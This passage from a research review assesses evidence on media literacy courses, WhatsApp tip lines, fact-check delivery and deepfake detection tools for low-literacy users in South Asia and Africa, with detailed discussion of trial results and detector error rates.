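Seabrooke and colleagues point out a problem for any study using average ratings: a lesson can appear to improve pupils' discernment when it has made them more suspicious but no more skilled. Suppose the scale stops at 4, and a pupil is so sure about seat belts that she would rate that claim 5 if she could. She rates the cow urine claim 3. If a lesson makes her half a point more doubtful of everything, her rating for seat belts stays at 4 because her belief is still above the top of the scale, while her rating for cow urine falls to 2.5. Her discernment, the gap between the two ratings, rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

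The Bihar pupils' high ratings of true claims could account for some of the first result. But those ratings, which had dipped slightly, recovered within four months, while ratings of false claims stayed low. If the pupils had only become suspicious for a while, their belief in false claims should have recovered too. This suggests that most of the gain was real learning.

#### Parents and behaviour

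The researchers also interviewed one parent or guardian in each household they phoned. Those whose children had taken the course were 0.27 SD better at judging health claims than those whose children had taken English classes, although the adults had never attended a class themselves. The children may have talked about the lessons while doing their homework, and the adults could have read the summary sheets in the house.

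Amar and colleagues found clear gains among parents only for health claims. Parents probably learned particular facts, while their children learned a method that also worked on political claims. A parent who has learned that cow urine does not cure disease can reject that claim in any format, including a deepfake, but has no new way to judge an unfamiliar claim.

To see whether pupils would act on what they had learned, interviewers let them enter a lottery for a subscription to either a respected Hindi newspaper or an entertainment magazine. Pupils could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help local officials dispel rumours in a crisis. The course made no overall difference to their choices. Most pupils in both groups gave the best possible answers, which left little room for improvement.

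Boys who had taken the course became more willing to act, but girls did not, though they had improved just as much at judging claims. Amar and colleagues attribute this to restrictions on girls' behaviour in public. Badrinathan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that "the social costs of speaking up are simply different for girls". The girls' gains are a reason to doubt that the Lahore result shows women learn less from such training. In Bihar, girls attended more often than boys, perhaps because the library was one of the few safe places they could spend time after school.

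Neither offer shows what pupils do when a frightening video arrives. The researchers had hoped to track vaccinations but could not get the records.

### Why the course worked better

Amar and colleagues overstate the case when they write that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South found no effect. Their own paper cites the gain in Côte d'Ivoire, and Ali and Qazi's feedback worked in Lahore. Amar and colleagues also mention a six-week course in Nigeria with positive results, but doubt them because the sample was small, lessons may have spread between groups and some participants did not comply. The Bihar course still had a much larger effect than any of the short lessons.

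| Lesson | Length | Learners | Gain in judging news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips to read online | A few minutes | Educated Indian internet users | 0.11 SD, fading later |
| Tips read aloud | A few minutes | Indian villagers | None found |
| Video | 3 minutes | Lahore social media users | None found |
| Video with personal feedback | Slightly longer | Lahore social media users | 0.14 SD, false stories only |
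| Video of a journalist | 4 minutes | People in Côte d'Ivoire | 0.12 to 0.15 SD |
| Home visit | Under an hour | WhatsApp users in Gaya | None found on average |
| Course | 6 hours over 14 weeks | Bihar pupils | 0.32 SD |

Teaching time alone does not explain the differences in the table, because four minutes in Côte d'Ivoire achieved more than most of an hour in Gaya. Repeating the same material several times may matter more than total time. In the Bihar data, pupils needed at least two sessions to show any gain, and three to improve on most outcomes. Amar and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased, since keen pupils attend more classes and might have learned more anyway.

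Good teachers probably helped. DataLEADS received 400 applications, chose 50 people, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. A separate consultant recruited the English teachers, so part of the measured effect could come from better teachers rather than the subject they taught. But having a human teacher is not enough, since the villagers who heard tips from an interviewer learned nothing. In Lahore, the interviewer helped people by explaining their mistakes to them, and the Bihar classes relied on discussion and practice.

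Badrinathan considers government backing the most important lesson of the trial, because it persuaded parents to send their children and encouraged pupils to take the classes seriously. The English course had the same backing, so backing alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. It may have made pupils more willing to believe what the teachers said about misinformation, but the trial did not test the classes without government backing.

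Relying on the state creates another difficulty. The political scientist John Marshall told Stanford Social Innovation Review that governments may not want such a course if their own politicians produce misinformation or gain from it. Bihar's government accepted one about health misinformation, but a state might be much less keen on lessons that use the ruling party's deepfakes as examples.

The course's subject could also explain why it avoided the backfire seen in Gaya. Health claims are less partisan than election rumours, and the pupils saw the political stories only in a survey, where nobody corrected them. Amar and colleagues found no difference between households that supported different parties. However, they were not allowed to ask pupils about party support, so they estimated it from local leaders' accounts of how each sub-caste voted. Such a rough measure could easily miss a real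 difference.

The effect of age is harder to assess. Pupils are used to tests, which may have helped them show what they had learned, whereas adults in the prebunking trials found the rating task strange. But the parents of trained pupils also did better when they rated claims by phone. The cleaner in Delhi would probably find a course built on written summaries and reverse image search hard to follow, and Marshall lists reaching adults who have left school among the main unsolved problems. The parents' gain is the closest evidence that such a course could help adults like her, but it depends on having a child in the class.

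The full course cost $4.84 per pupil. Amar and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $1 if ordinary schoolteachers taught it and start-up costs were excluded. But they avoided using schoolteachers because those in Bihar are overburdened and often absent, so the cheaper version is untested. A follow-on study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, which may show which parts of the method matter.

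### Lessons about deepfakes

The trial that should have answered the main question for low-literacy users has no published results. Ali and colleagues registered it in August 2023 and planned to finish by February 2024. The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, still lists the trial as ongoing.

Their plan included four kinds of lesson. One reminded people to think about accuracy and told them that deepfakes exist. Another gave tips for spotting fake news, including deepfakes. An inoculation lesson explained the strategies of people who make misinformation, and the last taught people to use a fact-checking service. The main measure was how often participants correctly judged news as true or false.

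In the first stage, the researchers would compare people who received the reminder with people who did not. In the second, they would give the reminder to everybody else and test the other three lessons. This stage would measure what each of these lessons adds to a reminder, which is less than its full effect. With 700 people per group, it could detect gains of roughly 0.15 SD, about the same as the effect of feedback in the earlier Lahore trial.

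LUMS reports that its researchers designed and tested a lesson about false audio, such as messages that impersonate public figures, and relied on influential people within communities to spread it. This approach suits users who trust a neighbour more than a website, but the summary gives no results. In a related project at the same university, Ali and Qazi (2025) registered a trial of lessons in the form of AI-generated podcasts, *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation*, which also has no results so far. People can follow a podcast without reading, and AI could make podcasts cheap to produce in many languages.

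The most detailed published comparison of deepfake lessons comes from the United States. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 people online and divided them into six groups, one of which had no lesson. The others received one of these:

- a written list of common errors in AI-generated images, such as inconsistent lighting or impossible anatomy
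- the same list with example pictures
- a game of finding the errors
- a series of images to judge, with the right answer after each one
- an explanation of how AI makes images

Everyone then judged 15 images as real or fake. The written list raised accuracy on deepfakes by 7.5 percentage points, and the list with pictures raised it by 13. Unlike several earlier lessons about fake images, these did not make people more doubtful of real images. Two weeks later, when participants judged a new set of images, the benefit had disappeared.

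A lesson that fades in less than two weeks would be nearly useless for an ordinary WhatsApp user. At the 2024 rate in Uttar Pradesh, an average user would receive an AI-made image about once every three weeks, so the training would usually have worn off before the next one arrived. AI images are probably more common now, but the lesson would still need frequent repetition.

Participants learned more from a written list with pictures than from text alone, which is more encouraging for people who read little. This doesn't show that pictures can replace text, though, because the participants still had the list to read, and online survey-takers read easily.

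Audio has had less study. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) describes an experiment that taught American undergraduates to listen for speech features that language experts use to identify fakes. Students in the comparison group only read a passage about audio deepfakes, yet their accuracy also improved slightly. The training's effect on how many clips students were unsure about differed between those who spoke English as a first language and those who did not. A lesson built around one language may therefore not work equally well for listeners who grew up with another, which would be a serious obstacle in countries with dozens of languages.

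Another experiment, in Colombia, tested whether a method that works on ordinary false news also works on AI video. Researchers asked some participants to judge the accuracy of a headline at the start of a survey. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes* reports that this prompt reduced people's intention to share false headlines but had no significant effect on sharing an AI-generated video. The video was harmless, and people may share a harmless video for fun even when they know it is fake. Methods that work on false headlines may therefore not work on AI video, but the experiment does not show that prompts would fail with a deepfake of a politician or a kidnapping.

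### Looking for flaws or checking the source

Some lessons teach people to look for mistakes in the picture or sound. Others teach them to ask where a message came from and whether anything else supports it. A fake video from Pakistan, described in a Dawn article that Asia News Network republished, shows how much these skills differ in practice. The video showed the face of the journalist Benazir Shah on another person's body. A reporter went through it frame by frame in video editing software. At the thirtieth frame, the skin tone flickered and the outline of the face rippled for a fraction of a second. The reporter then ran screenshots of the clip through Google Lens, and several results led to the original footage.

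Nobody watching the clip on a phone would have seen the flicker, and a better generator would not have produced it. Listeners already catch fewer fakes from newer speech generators than from older ones, and the list of errors in Geissler and colleagues' lesson will become outdated in the same way. Training people to find flaws could also do harm later if someone who has learned that fakes have strange hands takes normal hands as proof that a picture is real.

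Searching for the original is a more durable skill, but it works only if an original exists. It can expose a face swap, an old clip with a new caption or a film scene passed off as a kidnapping. It finds nothing for a scene that AI invented entirely, and a user may wrongly take the lack of matches to mean that the footage is new and genuine. Google Lens can't trace a voice note. None of the rural participants in Shahid and colleagues' interviews had looked anything up online, so even this skill would take a lot of teaching.

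People can ask who could confirm a message however convincing the fake is, and they can do so without reading or using mobile data. The health worker whom the Bihar teachers recommended, for example, can answer a question about a vaccine video whether or not AI made it. The pupils' gain on political stories suggests that habits like this can carry over to unfamiliar topics, although nobody tested the pupils on synthetic media.

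Plausibility is a riskier guide. Mohamed concludes that the Sudanese commenters who rejected the fake recording of their army commander did so mostly for political reasons, and they happened to be right. Encouraging people to ask "does this sound true?" could teach the same people to reject genuine evidence against their own side, much as BJP supporters in Gaya became less willing to recognise falsehoods that flattered their party. Teaching them to ask "who else would know?" would be safer, because the answer is a person or organisation they can contact.

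Some researchers doubt that skills are the right target. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge it. It concludes that motivating people to use the skills they have may be more useful than teaching new ones. That fits the Gaya sample, who already recognised most of the rumours, but not the Bihar pupils, who trusted almost everything. In the English group, 55% believed that exorcism cures snake bites. The combined studies also used fact-checked news stories, which people can often judge from general knowledge, but such knowledge is little help in deciding whether a village headman really recorded a warning about kidnappers.

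The useful lesson for a message like that is to ring the headman before forwarding it. A teacher could rehearse this aloud with people who cannot read, just as the Bihar pupils rehearsed disagreeing with a parent. None of these trials tested this kind of rehearsal.

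## Fact-checks, corrections and tip lines

A correction works only if somebody reports the false message, a checker finds out what is true, the answer reaches people who saw the message, and they accept it. Most trials have tested only the last two steps, and people who took in a correction usually believed the false claim less afterward. Most corrections probably fail before people take them in, because few people report a message they doubt, checking often takes days, and many people ignore a fact-check when it arrives.

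These trials used ordinary misinformation, so applying their results to deepfakes is extrapolation. But the Delhi trial provides evidence about synthetic media, because an AI-made presenter delivered the corrections.

### Reporting a suspicious message

A user can forward a doubtful message to a WhatsApp tip line as they would to any other contact, then wait for a reply. Forwarding requires no typing, so it suits people with limited literacy better than a web search does. But they need to know the number and doubt the message in the first place.

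The best-documented tip line is Checkpoint, which the Indian organisation PROTO ran from March to June 2019, around the general election. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella, Shahi and colleagues, 2022) compares what people sent to it with what circulated at the same time in more than 5,000 public political groups. The line received 157,995 messages. With exact duplicates removed, there were 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links. The total includes no voice notes or videos, so the study shows little about what people who cannot read would report.

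Tip line users submitted 67% of the images that people shared more than 100 times in the public groups, and 23% of equally popular texts. Published fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts, or about 10%. The researchers suspect that fact-checkers found most of their material on Facebook and Twitter, where they can see what is spreading.

About half of the images that appeared in both the tip line and the public groups reached the groups first. But about 80% of the most-shared tenth of these images reached the tip line first, presumably after circulating in private chats. Three quarters of the distinct images sent to the tip line never appeared in the public groups.

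PROTO told users that it could check and reply to only some messages. Many people wrote again to ask for their answer. Kazemi and colleagues did not have the replies, so they could not measure how many people got an answer or believed it.

### How long an answer takes

Checkpoint received about 1,300 messages a day, nearly half of them exact duplicates. By comparison, Chowdhury counts 1,067 fact-checks for BOOM in 2025, or about three a day. No fact-checking organisation could investigate every message sent to a busy tip line.

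A tip line doesn't need a separate fact-check for every message, because many people ask about the same thing. A journalist working with Kazemi and colleagues reviewed 559 groups of similar texts and found that 257 contained a checkable claim. People had submitted these claims 9,604 times, so each fact-check could have answered about 37 submissions on average. One misleading message about voters' rights arrived 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages.

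Timing is a harder problem. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* examined 580 claims in English, Hindi and Telugu, and found that fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days to debunk one. In the 2019 data, half of all reports about a typical claim arrived within five hours, and 90% within 128 hours. A two-day check would therefore end after most reports had arrived and most images in public groups had stopped circulating.

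Kazemi and colleagues found that 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the public groups came after somebody had first reported the item to the tip line. Even an instant answer that convinced everyone could have prevented only those shares. Real answers arrive days later and go only to the people who asked, so they would prevent far fewer.

Tip lines are most useful for claims that recur, because once a fact-checker has reviewed a kidnapping rumour, software can recognise the next version and reply immediately.

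### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and news organisations, runs the Deepfakes Analysis Unit and its tip line for synthetic media with support from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. People have been able to forward voice notes and videos to the tip line since April 2024, according to Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, describes the process in *Year of elections*. A chatbot asks the user for the file and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu about spotting synthetic media. Staff review the file, and if they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI, staff send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then writes a report, publishes it on its website and sends it to the user.

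The unit had reviewed hundreds of files by August 2024, which is very few for a country with hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users. The chatbot has more than 10,000 users, including fact-checkers and people outside India, according to the *Annual Report* of Tattle, the Indian organisation that helped to build it.

Raina does not report a turnaround time or the share of files that turned out to be AI-made. Most submissions were videos, and the unit found AI in them "in varying degrees". Tattle has prepared the unit's records for public release (Tattle, *What is the DAU*, 2026), so outsiders may soon be able to calculate the share. It would describe only files that somebody found suspicious enough to send, and some records will remain unsettled because detection tools contradicted each other.

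The unit checks whether AI made a recording, not whether the claim in it is true. It attaches its partners' fact-checks when they exist. When there are none, a user may easily take "no sign of AI" to mean "true", even for an old riot video with a false new caption.

The final report also doesn't suit the cleaner in Delhi. She can forward a voice note to the tip line without reading anything, but the detailed answer comes back in writing. A ten-second voice reply in Hindi would help her more.

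### Asking a chatbot

An AI chatbot could remove the wait. The low-paid workers whom Sohail and colleagues interviewed in Pakistan seldom took the time to check a story. The researchers then held two workshops with ten people, who liked the ideas of a fact-checking tool inside WhatsApp and a separate phone app but unanimously rejected smart glasses. From this they developed Pehchaan, a prototype that combines AI help on request with gradual lessons. Fifteen people tried it and responded well, which suggests people would accept such a tool, but the test did not measure whether it made them better at judging messages.

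A chatbot's answer may also be wrong. In November 2025, X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about deepfakes of the Pakistani journalist Benazir Shah, and it failed to identify the videos as AI-made, according to a Dawn article republished by Asia News Network. Wrongly telling users that a video is real could do more harm than giving no answer, since a user who had doubts may then forward it with confidence. Chatbots have improved a good deal since then, so this failure is weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistake.

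Chatbots should be better at checking claims than recordings, at least when the facts are online. They can look up whether a welfare scheme exists or whether salt water protects against Ebola, but they have no source to consult on whether a village headman recorded a warning last night.

Language is another limit, and the best evidence for this comes from software simpler than a chatbot. Kazemi and colleagues used a language model trained on English and six Indian languages to match new texts with earlier ones. They measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect matching and falls when the software misses true matches or reports false ones. The software scored 0.85 for English and Hindi but 0.73 overall, so it must have done considerably worse in the other languages tested. These scores are several years old and newer models are surely better, but the gap between large and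 small languages may persist.

Unlike digital fingerprints, matching by meaning can recognise the same lie in new words, as it did with the 213 versions of the voting message. It could therefore cope with some of the many variations that generative AI makes possible. For voice notes, the software would first have to transcribe the speech, in whatever dialect the speaker uses.

None of these studies measured how using a chatbot affected the beliefs of people with low literacy. A voice chatbot would suit them in principle, but they would also be the least able to notice its mistakes.

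### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

A fact-checker can send answers to everyone who signs up instead of waiting for questions. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation based in South Africa. The study enrolled 8,947 adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and 2021. Participants had to understand English and use WhatsApp. Their average age was 28, three quarters lived in urban areas, and 89% had secondary education.

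The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no fact-checks or one of four versions. Every two weeks for six months, Africa Check sent out three fact-checks, the same ones to each treated group, mostly of false stories then popular on South African social media. One group got a sentence about each story, with a link to the full article. The others got a podcast in which two hosts discussed the stories and explained how they had checked them. The podcast came in a long version, a shorter cut, and a more empathetic long version in which the hosts acknowledged that fear and concern for loved ones can lead anyone to believe a false story.

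All participants could also take short monthly quizzes that paid more for mostly correct answers. The quizzes covered the fact-checks for 83% of the treated participants. The other treated participants, like the untreated group, answered questions about popular culture, so they had no financial reason to read or listen to what Africa Check sent.

At the end of the study, participants rated two true and two false stories that Africa Check had not covered. Those given the paid fact-check quizzes were 0.06 SD better than the untreated group at telling them apart, and 0.11 SD more sceptical of four well-known conspiracy theories. *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the results for each version.

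| Version | People assigned | Gain in discernment | Gain in scepticism of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence texts | About 780 | 0.12 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Short podcast, 4–6 minutes | 1,576 | None detected | None detected |
| Long podcast, 6–8 minutes | 1,530 | None detected | 0.11 SD |
| Long podcast with empathy | 1,547 | 0.14 SD | 0.17 SD |

These are small gains. The Bihar course achieved 0.32 SD, although with teenagers and different questions.

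Discernment improved because people doubted the false stories more, while their belief in the true ones held steady. Bowles and colleagues infer that people had not simply become suspicious of everything. This is reasonable, but one of the true stories, that COVID-19 spreads through the mouth or nose, had an average rating of 4.45 on a five-point scale. As in Bihar, ratings this close to the top could hide a small rise in general suspicion.

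#### Payment

People who were not quizzed on the fact-checks gave them much less attention and were hardly better than the untreated group at judging new stories. This is probably the most important result for anyone planning such a service, because real fact-checkers do not pay their audience. The payments were small, averaging 155 rand (under $10) in total over six months for people who completed the study.

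Payment may have created a habit, because after it stopped, participants who had taken the fact-check quizzes were 14 percentage points more likely than the untreated group to ask for future podcasts. But about 75% of the untreated group also asked for them, which suggests that many people accept such an offer out of politeness. J-PAL reports that the researchers are now testing another way to win an audience, by having social media influencers in Kenya and South Africa distribute fact-checks.

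#### Why one sentence did as well as the best podcast

People clicked only about 11% of the links, so reading the full articles does not explain why the text group learned more. The sentence itself stated the conclusion, used almost no data and took a few seconds to read.

The podcast groups also received short written summaries of the fact-checks, though without the links. If the summaries alone were enough, these groups should have done equally well. Bowles and colleagues suspect that people who had been told to expect a podcast saw the task as more work. Listening rates were about the same for all three podcasts, so the empathetic version did not succeed by attracting more listeners. Its listeners remembered the fact-checks somewhat better, perhaps because they did not feel that the hosts were calling them stupid. Workers in Pakistan told Sohail and colleagues that they forward warnings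 out of duty to others. "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble," one said. People seem more likely to listen to a correction that respects this motive.

All the participants could read, so the text result does not show that writing is the best format for everyone. The trial did not test a ten-second voice note with the same sentence, the version that would matter most to people who read little. Other evidence favours audio. In Sierra Leone, Maike Winters and colleagues (2021) used WhatsApp to send short audio dramas correcting the common belief that typhoid and malaria always occur together, and listeners became less likely to hold it. Voice messages also corrected false claims better than text in the Indian and Pakistani work published by the Shorenstein Center. The text probably helped the South African group more because it was short than because it was written.

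#### Checking habits did not change

After six months, participants' knowledge of how to verify a story was 0.10 SD higher, and they trusted social media slightly less. But they did not check stories more often or change where they got their news. When they did check, they partly replaced traditional media with Africa Check.

The measure may have missed some change, because it was self-reported and people already claimed to check fairly often (3.8 out of 5). But people who know how to check can still lack the time or data to do it. Sharing less requires neither, and people in the text and empathetic podcast groups did report sharing less of what they saw on social media, by about 0.11 SD.

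About half of those who enrolled, 4,543 people, completed the final survey. Similar shares dropped out of each group, so the comparison between groups is fair, but the results describe people willing to stay for six months. The fact-checks date from before AI-made video was common. If the benefit came from greater caution about online stories in general, it might carry over to deepfakes, but nobody tested that.

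### Corrections from people listeners trust

Messages from an organisation that people already follow had larger effects in Zimbabwe. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, worked with Kubatana, a civil society group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. During the first COVID-19 lockdown, Kubatana sent one message a week for two weeks, in English, Shona and Ndebele. One explained how the virus spreads and why distancing helps, and the other debunked a fake cure. Randomly chosen subscribers got the message on Monday, and the rest got it on Saturday. A survey on Thursday compared the two groups.

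Those who had already received the message scored 0.26 SD higher on factual questions, or about seven percentage points. The researchers measured whether people were obeying the lockdown with a list experiment, which lets respondents admit to something without saying so directly. Some respondents saw four harmless activities and said how many they had done, but not which. Others saw the same four plus a visit to friends or relatives. If the average count is 0.37 higher for the longer list, about 37% of people made such a visit.

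That was the estimate for people still waiting for the message, compared with 7% for those who had received it. A fall of 30 percentage points from one WhatsApp message is hard to believe. The survey had only 868 responses, split among four groups, so the true effect could be much smaller. Only 1% to 2% of subscribers responded, and all of them had chosen to follow a human rights organisation. The result shows what a trusted sender can do with its own followers, but provides little evidence of how strangers would respond.

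Frequent messages can easily wear out subscribers' trust. Kubatana normally sent one message a week, and the study tripled that. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation, and survey responses halved in the second week.

Corrections from platforms seem to do less. In the Facebook Messenger experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, Offer-Westort and colleagues found that warning flags on posts and links to related articles did not reduce willingness to share false posts about COVID-19, while the prompt to think about accuracy reduced it by 2.3 percentage points.

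In a private group, only another member can correct a message straight away. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, tested corrections of this kind in an online experiment with about 5,100 Indians. A correction from another user substantially reduced belief in false claims, including claims tied to religious or political identity. Adding a source to the correction made little difference in most cases.

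This is encouraging because a group member can send a correction by voice note in seconds, without a link. It is also a little worrying, because people who accept a bare "that's fake" about a false video may also accept it about a real one. The experiment was not designed to test this, but the suspicion of genuine recordings that Müller and Choong found makes it a real risk.

The larger obstacle is that group members hardly ever speak up, as the donated WhatsApp messages from India, Indonesia and Colombia showed. One of the Pakistani workers told Sohail and colleagues that when in doubt, "I stay quiet so that the matter doesn't spread further." This keeps the worker from spreading the rumour but leaves the rest of the group believing it.

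Correcting a relative can also damage a woman's standing in the family. In Delhi, 59 women told Rani and colleagues that they would hesitate to pass on a health video for this reason. One expected that her husband and mother-in-law would "feel I am acting too clever". False claims may also come from people more powerful than a relative. Alt News' *Deepfakes and AI supercharged disinformation, propaganda in 2025 like never before* (2025) covers 39 AI-made items, 10 of which political parties, politicians or news media had promoted as real.

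### An AI-made health worker in Delhi

Rani and colleagues tested whether it matters who delivers a correction when the presenter is AI-generated. They interviewed 12 doctors, pharmacists and community health workers to identify common false beliefs about women's health, then wrote a script about ten of those beliefs. They used Google's video generator to produce the lesson as 93 short clips.

The researchers made two versions of the video with the same Hindi script. Ganga Devi, who looked like a health worker from the viewers' own community, presented one, and Amy, who looked Western, presented the other. Of the 434 women, 188 saw Ganga Devi, 162 saw Amy and 84 saw no video. Interviewers questioned the women in private, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from −1 (full belief in the false claims) to +1 (full rejection).

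| | Ganga Devi | Amy |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the video | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Score straight after | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Gain straight after | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gain three weeks later | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Ganga Devi's viewers gained about twice as much, but the gain was modest. The test had five questions, and moving one answer by one step on the five-point scale changes the score by 0.1, so their average gain was equivalent to moving one answer by slightly more than one step.

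The published reduction of 30% makes the effect look larger because it compares Ganga Devi's viewers with the 84 women who saw no video and scored 0.04. Ganga Devi's viewers had scored 0.20 before watching, so more than half of the final gap already existed. Measured from their own starting scores, they moved about 15% of the way to full rejection, and Amy's viewers moved about 7%. These figures could still include some politeness towards the interviewer, because the no-video group answered the questions only once. The comparison between the two presenters is the most reliable result, since both groups watched a video and answered the same questions.

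Ganga Devi's viewers outscored Amy's straight after the video and again three weeks later, but not at two weeks. Amy's viewers had improved by the second week and slipped back by the third. Rani and colleagues cannot explain this because they did not follow up the group that saw no video. Women from the same literacy centre may also have seen different videos and talked about them. A woman's score at one session only weakly predicted her score at the next.

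The lead did not extend to questions that the women had not answered before watching. The two groups scored about the same on these, allowing for chance, even though the video had discussed the beliefs they covered. Being asked about a belief beforehand may have made women listen for the answer. If so, tip line users may listen especially closely because they have just asked a question.

The advantage was also concentrated in beliefs that families and neighbours enforce, such as the idea that infertility is always the woman's fault. After three weeks, Ganga Devi's lead was 0.19 on such beliefs but only 0.04 on gaps in medical knowledge, such as whether vaccines cause infertility. A likely explanation is that someone who looks like a neighbour shows that people like the viewer can hold a different opinion, whereas an account of how a vaccine works depends less on who gives it.

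The trial did not include a video with a real health worker. It therefore shows that synthetic video can persuade women who read little, but not that it persuades them more than ordinary video would. A real worker reading the same script might have done better than both presenters. The argument for using AI here is that it costs less, because a team can adapt a lesson to each community without filming a new presenter. Delivery costs the same, because somebody still has to bring the video to women who cannot use a phone without help.

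Although both presenters had introduced themselves as artificial, about half of the viewers later told interviewers that the woman on screen was real. Several called her "Ganga didi" (elder sister Ganga). The false impression was harmless here, but a forger could use the same method to create a trusted-looking neighbour who warns people against vaccines.

### When the false message is a deepfake

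A checker can sometimes correct a fake without establishing how somebody made it. If a clip appears to show Modi promising free motorcycles, the checker can ask the relevant ministry whether the scheme exists. The answer is the same for a deepfake, an impersonator or a misleading edit, and "there is no such scheme" is easier to understand than an explanation of voice cloning. Barbara Whitaker, verification editor at the news agency AP, told Digiday in *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* that her team handles sophisticated fakes "as we always have", with reverse image search, other standard tools and experts. She added that this gets harder as fakes improve.

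How long a fact-check takes depends largely on whether original footage exists. When a second deepfake of Benazir Shah appeared on 18 November 2025, the Dawn reporter found the source footage with Google Lens and disproved the video in five minutes. More than 180,000 people had already watched it. Another clip appeared to show Pakistani soldiers abusing a Baloch woman in a desert. The whole scene was AI-generated, so there was no source footage to find. The reporter had to check the frames and audio, and found gibberish on the name tags, an American accent and 0.21 seconds of total silence at the start, which an outdoor recording would not contain.

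Fact-checks take longest when the whole dispute is about whether a recording is genuine. If a leaked call seems to show a candidate arranging a bribe, the candidate's denial doesn't settle the matter, because a guilty person would deny it too. The checker needs a technical examination, and the file has often been through several phones by then. Tech Policy Press' *Five things 2025 taught us about AI deception and detection* describes a supposed WhatsApp conversation involving the former Bolivian president Evo Morales. The examiners received a recording of the audio playing on another device, and re-recording makes traces of AI harder to find.

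In these cases a tip line may have to reply before it knows the answer. It could send a voice note within minutes saying that nobody has confirmed the recording and asking the user not to forward it yet. None of the trials tested a provisional reply like this, so it is not known whether people would wait.

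## Detection tools, labels and laws

Detection software could give a tip line the quick answers that human checkers cannot. Some programs make almost no mistakes on clean laboratory files, but most do little better than guessing on recordings taken from social media. These tests measure how accurately software identifies synthetic media, not whether its answers help anyone.

### How a detector scores a file

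A detector learns from thousands of recordings marked as real or fake. To check a new voice note, it typically takes about four seconds of sound, measures the energy at each pitch over time, and scores how closely the pattern resembles the fakes. Someone must choose the score above which a recording counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings.

Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER). They move the threshold until the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing at random.

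The most encouraging result for a South Asian language is for Urdu, in *Deepfake Audio Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Owais, Jadoon and colleagues, 2026). With a dataset of 6,793 clips, half of them real, the best detector, adapted from the speech recognition model Whisper-small, had an equal error rate of 15.88%, meaning it misclassified about 16% of real clips and the same share of fakes. With 20,383 clips, the rate fell to 0.50%, or about 15 mistakes in a test of 3,057 clips.

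Real voice notes would almost certainly produce more errors. The added fakes came from the same speech generators as the original ones, so the detector had already trained on examples from the generators used in the test. The researchers checked the effects of noise, pitch and speed, but not of the compression that messaging apps apply. Small technical choices also mattered. Measuring the sound differently raised another detector's EER on the larger collection from 0.52% to 25.08%. The Whisper detectors sometimes flagged genuine speech from poor microphones, a serious fault in a tool for people with cheap phones.

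### Why detectors fail on social media files

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected 24,529 speech clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages, including Hindi. The clips came from seven platforms, among them Facebook, YouTube and TikTok but not WhatsApp. Seven of the 11 detectors they tried had an equal error rate below 2% on a standard laboratory test, but all 11 had rates between 40% and 50% on the new collection. The three detectors they examined by language had rates of 37% to 47% on Hindi, though the Hindi sample was small.

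Compression is one likely reason detectors miss AI-made videos shared online. To shrink a file, software discards fine detail that people barely notice, and generators leave many of their traces in that detail. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by putting 10,000 video clips, about 70% of them AI-made, through simulated uploads to WhatsApp, TikTok and four other platforms. When each of 18 detectors was set to wrongly flag only 1% of real clips, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. On a separate set of clips, one of the best detectors fell from strong performance to near chance within five rounds of compression.

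Forwarding a video on WhatsApp normally passes on the same file, so a clip forwarded five times has not necessarily been compressed five times. Repeated compression is more likely when people save a clip and post it again on another app. A single round may harm detection less. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a newer detector that, after fairly strong compression, still ranked fakes above real clips more than 92% of the time on average. *DailyBench* (2026) found that compression hides the traces many image detectors use, but that some methods hold up. Compression therefore does not always make detectors fail, though a tip line cannot know how many times a file has been compressed.

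People often re-record audio, for example by playing a voice note on one phone and recording it with another. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on audio re-recorded with 109 combinations of speakers and microphones. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2% on the re-recorded audio.

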